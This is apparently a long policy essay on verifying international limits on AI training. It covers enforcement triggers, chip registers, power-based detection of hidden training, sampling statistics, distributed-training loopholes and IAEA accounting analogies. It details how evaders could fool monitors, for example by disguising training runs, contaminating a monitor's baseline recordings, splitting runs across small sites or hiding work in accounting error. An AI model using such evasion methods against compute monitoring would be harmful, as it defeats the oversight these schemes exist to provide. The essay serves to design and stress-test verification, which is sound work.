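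The test-ban talks of early 1963 are Daley's main historical example. Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections provided assurance because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. Each government's number reflected how much uncertainty it was prepared to accept, rather than a technical expert's calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification.

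Opponents of a comprehensive ban correctly argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the ones most favourable to a cheater. Daley expects similar disputes over training limits, with some "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements. Such doubts can wreck a treaty before anyone signs it, even under a violation trigger. Under a verification trigger, they could also set off enforcement afterwards, so a government that wanted to slow down a rival would benefit whenever someone imagined a new way to evade the limit.

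Daley proposes testing such doubts jointly, using evasion scenarios agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. He also wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected party check what was collected. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it.

How far opponents could slow it depends on why they keep raising the standard. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which political actors decide how much risk is tolerable. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes so much trouble only because monitoring usually does threaten security. If they are right, a method that leaked very little would make the opponents' demands much less persuasive. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives their view some support, since on their account the United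 States and the Soviet Union could agree to inspections once they judged the risk to their secrets to be mild. But missiles are easier to separate from a country's other secrets than a training run is.

Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative." He would settle for catching serious cheating early enough to respond, using monitoring that states can safely accept and openly stating the remaining uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman's model also supports accepting less than certainty, because a workable deal in it never needs perfect detection. A verification trigger can likewise tolerate some doubt, and the statement of uncertainty Daley asks for would help drafters decide how much.

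### Who would refuse to join

A state or company that expects false alarms can avoid them by staying out of the agreement. It has to weigh the risk of being wrongly made to halt training against the benefit of restraining its rivals, and the two leading AI powers may both dislike that bargain. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A country that is behind might suspect that the leader would use every unexplained gap in the evidence to hold it back. Daley notes that the leader may also be reluctant if it believes a large enough lead would bring a lasting advantage.

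The historical record is discouraging too. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It also argues that some problems in verifying limits on AI may have no technical solution.

But weak enforcement can also discourage parties from joining an agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed verification of a slowdown, with the same rules applying to every company at the same time. A company that slows down alone may fall behind a less cautious competitor, so it has little reason to sign an agreement that lets the competitor keep training after losing its logs.

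Mistrust does not rule out strict verification either. Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and that rivals who expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Fear of false alarms will probably keep some parties out, but drafters can influence how many by choosing how much doubt triggers a halt and how burdensome the halt is.

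### Who addresses the trigger, and who only verification

Few people writing about AI agreements have taken a position on what should trigger enforcement when compliance is in doubt. Baker and colleagues come closest. They propose responses to both refusal and ambiguous findings, but do not say how much doubt would justify a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly leaves enforcement aside. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access, but he does not settle whether missing evidence alone should trigger them.

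Advocates of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, have the strongest reason to want a verification trigger. If a single secret project could kill everyone, as they fear, even a small chance of missing it outweighs many wrongful halts. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a ban in *Persuasion* in June 2026. He proposes a "trust but verify" regime whose members would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders developing superintelligence. He does not say what members should do about a country whose compliance they cannot confirm. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does at least forbid concealment that impedes verification. Miotti also warns that within a few years superintelligence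 might require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible, in which case a verification trigger would apply to practically every country.

Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, supports an IAEA for AI, with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He concludes from the Iranian case that such a body may be necessary but would not be sufficient. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, he writes, and Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspections could not easily settle. Brundage expects inspections of AI to leave similar questions open, such as whether a company has disabled a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

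His essay is about verification in general. He thinks inspectors could probably keep track of the world's ten largest data centres but would find the top thousand much harder. For the trigger, this means that failing to verify one of the ten would be a real warning, while failures among the smaller sites would be routine.

Critics reject the whole comparison with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium, and that its strategic value increases by degrees, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. It recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications instead. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attacks the NPT's record, noting that four more countries have acquired nuclear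 weapons since the treaty and arguing that American protection did more than the treaty to stop allies from building their own.

Neither article discusses acting on a failure to verify, but the point about degrees weakens the case for a strict trigger. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with slightly less, so a gap in the logs just big enough for such a run is a poor reason to shut down a cluster. It would be far more alarming if enough uranium for a country's first bomb were missing. A gap large enough for a run at a hundred times the limit would be a stronger reason for a shutdown.

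*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026, five days after the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. Its abstract covers verification in general and mentions neither a trigger nor consequences for a party that fails, which is understandable in a paper meant to support dialogue between two governments that have not agreed on any limit. Both governments would need checkable claims before they could adopt a verification trigger, because inspectors cannot report a failure to verify until the parties have agreed on exactly what a developer has to show.

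## What evidence could show that no prohibited training took place?

Inspectors can conclude that a developer stayed within a training limit only if they know about every relevant chip, can account for each chip's time, and can confirm that each workload was what the developer declared and that nobody split one large run into several small ones. They could start counting chips almost immediately. In experiments published in 2026, researchers distinguished ordinary training from other work with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy. However, the experiments used at most eight chips at a time or simulated a data centre, and some disguised training still escaped detection. Most other verification methods exist only as designs.

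A gap in any of the four undermines the whole conclusion. If inspectors are 95 per cent sure of each, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 81 per cent sure of all four. The other 19 per cent is the chance that there is a gap somewhere, and the chance that somebody used one for a forbidden run is smaller. Overlapping methods help, because if two independent methods each miss one hidden run in ten, only one in a hundred escapes both. Baker and colleagues therefore want six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. But real methods are rarely that independent. For example, an operator who smooths out a chip's power draw would mislead both a sensor inside the chip and a clamp on its power cable.

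### Finding every chip

The records of declared clusters cannot reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors need another way to find it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centres. The 2024 report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Few companies are involved in making AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips at the factory and follow them to their data centres. Owners would declare the chips already in use, and inspectors would then count them and install cameras to check that none leave.

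According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, states could begin such inspections almost immediately with current technology if they let inspectors into the buildings. A complete initial inventory is difficult to compile, and any chip left out stays unregistered until someone finds it. Factory records cover future chips well, but inspectors depend on old sales records and owners' honesty for chips already sold.

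Signal delays could also help to prove where a chip is. Several servers in known places send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. To stop another device from answering in its place, the chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract that key from today's chips and fake the location. Unlike counting, this method therefore has to wait for better protection against tampering.

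Nuclear inspectors also start from an inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. She considers how complex each would be technically, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could work. She discusses three tools in detail:

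| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public sources, updated twice a day | Public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states, beyond their legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of computing use | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all chips, servers, memory and network equipment in a data centre | Low |

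The ratings are almost the reverse of how much each tool would help show that no prohibited training took place. Researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, and it might lead inspectors to a suspicious warehouse. But finding no such warehouse in newspapers and shipping records is weak evidence that none exists. Developers choose what to include in voluntary reports. Only the itemised list gives inspectors a total to check everything else against, as the IAEA does when it compares a plant's declared material with its own measurements. Krawec rates the list low mainly because no authority can demand it. A treaty could create such an authority, so the low rating reflects the lack of an agreement more than any difficulty in counting chips.

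Even with a good chip register, inspectors need to search for chips that are not on it. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they require. Some, such as intelligence gathering and satellite imagery, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Whistleblowers may also know of a hidden site. None of these sources shows how many chips inspectors have missed.

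### Accounting for each chip's time

Once inspectors know a chip exists, they need to know what it was used for. A record signed by the chip is harder to change than the developer's own logs, which the developer can edit. The chip would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of its memory contents at a given moment, and sign it with its secret key. Altering the record later would invalidate the signature.

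The signature shows which chip issued the record, but a developer who controls the chip's software might get the chip to sign a false one, so the software has to be secure too. Baker and colleagues say that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, and they think signed records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of all the technical methods. They also list severe problems. A government may not trust chips that a rival's companies designed, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

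An alternative is to attach a separate, sealed processor to each existing chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips that chip could communicate with. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Two years later, the November 2026 revision of *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) still describes tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity as not yet existing.

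Inspectors could also measure computing without relying on the chip, by installing their own power meter on the supply cable. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used should limit how much computing took place. But Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied about 25-fold across number formats and values, and about twofold within a single format. A large number of low-energy operations can therefore draw as much power as a small number of high-energy ones.

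In the worst case, inspectors using a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity refers to the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up about 42 per cent of capacity. Hidden work could then fill all the remaining time, so inspectors would learn nothing from the meter that they could not have worked out from the idle hours. This bound is deliberately cautious and combines the conditions most favourable to a cheater. The most the researchers showed a cheater could hide was 0.41 times capacity.

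The bound fell to 0.059 with additional checks, including re-running the declared work under the observed conditions. So power readings are far more useful for testing a detailed declaration than for replacing one. The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

Inspectors could also check the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would remove places in the traffic where someone could hide a message, then send inspectors hashes of everything that passed. The developer would keep the data. Months later, inspectors could pick some of the hashes and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would compare with the declared workloads.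 If the developer had changed the data, it would no longer match the hashes inspectors held.

The design also protects the developer by letting it check that the inspectors receive only hashes. An optical splitter would send the developer a copy of everything that went to the inspectors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

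A forbidden run could still take place inside the building, because the device would only make it difficult to send the trained model out through the cables. The 40-billion-parameter model in the invented case would fit on a memory stick, so inspectors would also need to control who and what enters or leaves. The researchers assume this physical monitoring but do not design it.

### Sampling the records

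Inspectors cannot repeat everything that a large cluster did, but they do not need to, because they can check a sample. Yonadav Shavit worked out how in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Its full design is now mainly of historical interest, but later proposals still use its central idea.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read these fingerprints. The developer then has to explain each one with a training record, which includes the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the training and check that they arrive at nearly the same model. A fingerprint that matches none of the declared runs reveals an undeclared one, even if it comes from a single chip.

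Suppose a forbidden run used a fraction f of the chips. A chip chosen at random has a probability of 1 − f of not having taken part, so the probability that n such chips all missed the run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one that took part is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors would need to check about 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in a prohibited run, if the run used 1 per cent of the chips. They would need to check about 3,000 if it used 0.1 per cent. The number of checks depends on the fraction of chips used and hardly at all on the total number of chips. If a run used 5,000 of a country's 5 million chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks, which is a lot of work but far less than checking all 5 million.

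A cheater can make f smaller by using fewer chips, but then the run takes longer. A run at the invented limit needs about 694,000 chip-hours, so it would last 19 months on 50 chips, which is 1 per cent of the invented cluster. Regular sampling would give inspectors many chances to find it.

The formula assumes that every chip that took part holds a trace of the run, that nobody has erased or replaced the trace, and that inspectors will always recognise it. If they recognise it only with probability d, f in the formula becomes fd, so at d = 0.5 the 300 checks become about 600. If the developer can wipe the records, d is zero and no number of checks will help. The sample also has to come from a complete list of chips, and the developer must not be able to predict which ones inspectors will choose.

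The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen hashes would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing false records if 0.1 per cent of records were false.

To re-run the sampled work, inspectors need computers that both they and the developer trust, because the developer will not otherwise hand over its code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Two honest runs of the same job can also give slightly different results, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without letting a false record pass. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

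### Telling training from other work

Re-running covers only the jobs that the developer declared. To find undeclared jobs, inspectors need an outward sign of what a chip is doing, and training leaves one in the chip's power draw. When a model answers a user, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and then applies the changes. That last step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops. In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together, about once a second.

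Four papers test how well inspectors could use such signs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar values once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped an external probe around a chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe on one chip, but compared its readings with recordings of permitted work.

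| Test | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise in the test | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | 98% accuracy | 43% detected | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule | One H200 chip, 17 models |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% in a day | Simulated data centre |
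| Kimpson, November | 100% detected | At least 99.9% detected | One H200 chip, one small model |

The results are better than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted in 2024, when it said that classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. But the percentages are not directly comparable, and the highest ones come from the narrowest test. Kimpson did not include the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier experiments on real chips, and none of the disguises in his test adapted to the detector.

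The tests also differ in whom inspectors have to trust. Rahman and Tajdari covered the widest range of hardware, but their method works only if the operator cannot tamper with the readings, and an operator who controls the software could replace them with old ones from a permitted job. A probe or meter that belongs to the inspectors avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Clamping a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a big job. One meter for the whole building would be much easier to install, but so far the evidence that it would work comes from simulated data.

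Disguising a training run slows it or increases the computing it needs, which may matter as much as the detection rates. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the same model. The disguise that worked best in the simulated data centre did not slow the chips, but in small experiments it required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. At the upper end, a six-day run would take 22 days, which gives inspectors more time to notice it. A government determined to build a forbidden model might still accept the extra time and computing.

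### What an alarm means

Kimpson's method checks whether a chip is doing anything other than its declared work, while the other three check whether it is training. Inspectors using his method therefore do not have to anticipate every way of disguising training. They record the chip's current during each permitted job and set an alarm for anything that looks different. Over a day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds.

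The recordings are the weak point. If inspectors forget to record a permitted job, the monitor usually raises an alarm almost continuously while that job runs, so they soon notice the mistake. It is much worse if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because even a little training then can make the monitor miss later training while it still raises no alarms during normal work. Kimpson advises inspectors to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

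This is a problem for a treaty that allows small training runs. A developer permitted to do such runs would have to declare them, so the recordings of its normal work would contain training from the start. In Kimpson's experiment, when full training made up 7 per cent of the recordings of normal work, the monitor no longer flagged a separate run of the same kind. The method is therefore best suited to clusters that have declared only inference. Where small runs are legal, inspectors would still need another way to measure the size of each run.

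An alarm also doesn't prove that a model was being trained. Kimpson's monitor reacted as strongly to scientific calculations as to training. It also reacted to a training run that threw away every change to the model. In the simulated data centre, other machinery with a regular cycle of about a second could also set off an alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which may have an innocent explanation.

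Monitoring could produce too many false alarms for inspectors to investigate individually. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, the invented cluster of 5,000 chips would produce about 570 an hour. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because one alarm is far too few for a reliable estimate and the chip was answering requests for only about half an hour of the 8.8. Either way, inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, which makes sense because a large training run uses many at once.

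A meter for the whole building would be easier to manage. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a day of observation with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, inspectors who checked a site every day would get roughly one false alarm every three years.

### Ruling out a run in pieces

Inspectors could know about every chip and correctly identify every job, and still miss a forbidden run made up of permitted ones. A developer might declare ten runs of 10²³ FLOP, each of which continues training the model that the previous one produced. Together they reach the hypothetical limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A fairly simple remedy, in principle, is that the developer has to declare which model each run started from, and inspectors add up all the training that went into the final model. They can check the declared starting model when they re-run part of the job.

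A run spread over many places at once is harder to rule out. The main defence is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their changes to all its parameters, whereas a model that answers users only has to send text. For the 40-billion-parameter model, one full exchange is about 80 gigabytes, while a page of text is a few kilobytes. The exchange would take about 26 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, compared with about a second for a typical training step.

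According to the report, engineers could build bandwidth limits with minor modifications to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. This makes bandwidth limits one of the more practical technical methods. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists them as an option, along with limits on how fast chips may calculate and which number formats they may use. Chips that physically cannot train would be an even stronger safeguard, but today's specialised inference chips were not designed to resist a determined state. All these restrictions would also slow honest developers' permitted training.

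Slow connections hinder distributed training but don't prevent it, because chips can work separately for a while and exchange their changes less often. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how much this weakens the draft treaty. The treaty requires owners to register any "covered chip cluster", which originally meant a group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or have been networked to work together. Splitting a run over many small sites was therefore already forbidden, but each site could stay below the size that requires registration, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

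A MIRI researcher built a simulator of such networks that extrapolates from published experiments with distributed training to sizes that nobody has tried. Based on the simulations, MIRI added a second limit to the definition of a covered cluster, which now also includes any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the old definition an evader could put more of them at each site without registering. According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model at the scale of today's most advanced ones and requires five times as many sites.

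MIRI thinks an evader is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any of them could report it. Inspectors who found one site might also trace its connections to others. This is plausible for a run of that size, but the estimate depends on how well the extrapolation holds and whether distributed training methods improve.

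The argument is much weaker for smaller runs. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical cluster, 100 sites with 16 H100s each would take 18 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, plus the delay from their slow connections. Hiding 100 sites is far easier than hiding tens of thousands. A treaty with a low training limit would therefore have to require registration of much smaller groups of chips, or its opening inventory would have to account for nearly every chip so that an evader could not collect 1,600 unnoticed.

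## How large an unexplained gap should count as a failure?

Even an honest account of a large data centre will leave some chip time unexplained, so drafters of a verification trigger have to decide how much unaccounted compute inspectors may overlook. A gap big enough for a forbidden run is a good reason to ask questions, but for large owners it can't be enough on its own to establish a failure. The IAEA works with the nuclear equivalent, roughly the material needed for one bomb. In the largest plants, ordinary measurement error is many times bigger than that, yet the Agency doesn't report a failure every year. The owner of a million chips would have the same problem on a larger scale.

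### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacturing.

How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary set matching timeliness goals of one month, three months and one year, which it could relax for states with the broader conclusion. The one-month goal is a compromise, since a state could finish a bomb's metal parts two or three weeks before the deadline.

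Inspectors also choose two probabilities in advance. The detection probability is the chance that they detect a diversion if one occurred. For sampling plans, the Agency commonly aims for 20, 50 or 90 per cent. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody took any. The 2001 edition put it at 5 per cent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as a typical value. The Agency keeps it low because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

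### A plant that can lose ten bombs' worth on paper

To find out whether material is missing, inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, adds 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with 104 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. In a store of sealed, countable items, MUF should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, MUF is almost never zero, because material sticks to pipes and every scale and chemical analysis is slightly off. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

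This problem is severe at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium. Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002) and *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* both say that Japan's plant at Rokkasho could separate up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. For a plant of this type, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation) when the operator balances its plutonium accounts. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

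Suppose inspectors balance the books once a year and accept a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. They would raise an alarm when material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeded about 2.3 standard deviations, or 186 kg. If the state diverted 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, so the test would be almost useless for detecting a diversion of that size. The chance of an alarm would reach 90 per cent only if the state diverted about 290 kg, enough for 36 bombs.

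More frequent balances help detect a sudden theft. In one month the plant would process about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, less than a significant quantity. But a state that takes 700 grams a month would have 8 kg within a year, and the loss would not stand out in any monthly balance. Adding up the months helps only if the errors are random. Random errors partly cancel, which leaves an uncertainty of about 23 kg for the year. If one badly calibrated instrument causes all the errors, they add up to 80 kg.

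CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, makes a similar point about Japan's published figures, that annual gaps each below one significant quantity can add up to more than one over several years. Something like this had already happened at Tokai, an older and smaller Japanese plant. In 2003 Japan reported a cumulative shortfall there of 206 kg of plutonium over about 25 years, and later cut the figure to 59 kg after attributing much of the difference to waste and radioactive decay. Even the lower figure was more than seven significant quantities, but the Board of Governors made no finding against Japan.

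### What the Agency does instead

The IAEA checks whether measurement error could explain the material unaccounted for (MUF). If it could, inspectors treat the figure as unremarkable, however many bombs that much material could make. They also track the running total over several years, because random errors should mostly cancel out, while steady theft would push the total in one direction. If error can't plausibly explain a result, inspectors treat it as an anomaly that the operator must resolve.

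The weakness is that an operator can divert material without falsifying anything, counting on measurement error to hide the loss. The Agency calls this "diversion into MUF". An operator with poor instruments can hide more this way than one with good instruments. To keep operators from making a large gap acceptable by measuring badly, the Agency compares each plant's measurement uncertainty with the international standard for its type.

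Inspectors also rely on evidence that does not depend on the material balance. Seals, cameras and unattended sensors can show whether anybody moved material out of its declared path. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japan have jointly run an on-site laboratory since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, so inspectors can analyze samples without first sending them to Austria. These measures make it harder to remove material secretly, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the balance from 80 kg to 8 kg.

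Some critics want a stricter standard. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* argues that states should not be allowed to run nuclear fuel plants without highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion. The equivalent rule for AI would forbid anyone to operate more chips than inspectors can account for, which would be far more drastic than a training limit.

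### Accounts for chip time

Chips resemble both kinds of nuclear material. The chips can be counted, so if a register lists 5,000 and inspectors find 4,990, somebody has to explain the missing ten. Their time is more like the plutonium in the pipes, because inspectors know the total but have to estimate how much went to each use. Any time they cannot confirm as either work or idleness is unaccounted compute, like the 1.08 million chip-hours in the invented cluster's nine missing days.

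The most detailed public scheme for such accounts is in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026). The paper proposes slowing AI progress by moving computing power away from making models more capable and towards serving customers. In its example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research if it isn't slowing down and 20 per cent if it is. An outsider needs some way to check which of these a company is doing.

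The scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, type of chip, time window and owner. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, and a note of which other jobs they started. Logs of inference include the model and the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training.
2. It converts the different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work into capabilities and other uses, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute stood idle, for example as spare machines or in new racks that had not started work.
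3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not withstand a company that wanted to cheat. In the published reports, they worry most about the use of computing power outside the company's own accounts and the mislabelling of capabilities research as something else. Either can happen without an outright lie, because people under pressure to reach a target tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even if a company had strong reasons to cheat, but nobody has tested that figure on a real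 company.

### What six per cent would leave open

Consider a company with one million H100-equivalents. Each can perform at most 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second (990 TFLOP), and in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, the company has

10⁶ × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Six per cent of this is about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 750 training runs at the hypothetical limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the 6 per cent error applied only to the 20 per cent reported as capabilities research, it would be enough for 150 runs.

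However, the 6 per cent is the possible error in how a company divides its compute between broad uses, and it is quite good for that purpose. If a company reports 20 per cent for capabilities and the true figure is 26, it has still cut the share drastically from 66. AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests reserving 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The same accuracy would be less adequate there, because the 5 per cent left for capabilities is smaller than the error.

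The error is also the sum of many small doubts. An auditor may be unsure how to classify a thousand experiments, how many H100s an older chip is equivalent to, or how long some spare machines stood idle. Sometimes the auditor knows that a job was small and doubts only its label. Spread evenly, an error of 6 per cent comes to about 86 minutes per chip per day, in short intervals across many buildings. A large training run needs chips that are free at the same time and have fast connections to each other, so much of this time would be useless for it.

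This is less reassuring if the company can choose which hours are in doubt. Honest mistakes would be scattered, but a cheater would try to concentrate the doubtful hours in one place, for example by reporting that a well-connected cluster of 60,000 chips was serving customers while it trained a model. Those chips make up 6 per cent of the company's total and could finish a training run at the limit in about 12 hours. This is the computing equivalent of diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for) in nuclear safeguards. An auditor who reports only a company-wide error rate can't distinguish cheating from honest mistakes, but one who also reports where and when the doubtful hours occurred often can.

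The same percentage is far less alarming for a smaller owner or a shorter period:

| Chips owned (H100-equivalents) | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP within 6% of a year | Runs within 6% of two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 75 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 750 | 29 |

For the hypothetical cluster, accounts with a 6 per cent error would rule out a complete forbidden run within any two-week period, but not one spread over 14 weeks. Raising the limit would also make forbidden runs harder to hide. If the treaty allowed runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, even the company with a million chips could not hide a forbidden run within its yearly accounting error.

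Accounts like these therefore can't by themselves enforce a low training limit on a large company. The company with a million chips would need accounts accurate to within 0.008 per cent to rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is more than a hundred times better than the IAEA expects from a plutonium plant. Inspectors would also need the other methods, such as sampling individual chips, to show that the unexplained hours were not used for training.

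### How often an honest party sets off the alarm

Suppose inspectors test every party's accounts once a month, and a compliant party has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test. If the tests are independent, a compliant party has a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm a year. With 20 compliant parties, inspectors should expect about twelve false alarms a year.

Drafters could instead aim for a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over the whole year. Each monthly test would then need a false-alarm rate of about 0.43 per cent, and inspectors would miss more violations. Suppose, for illustration, that honest gaps have a standard deviation of 1,000 chip-hours and a violation adds 3,000. Lowering the monthly false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.43 per cent would reduce the share of such violations caught by each test from 91 per cent to 64 per cent.

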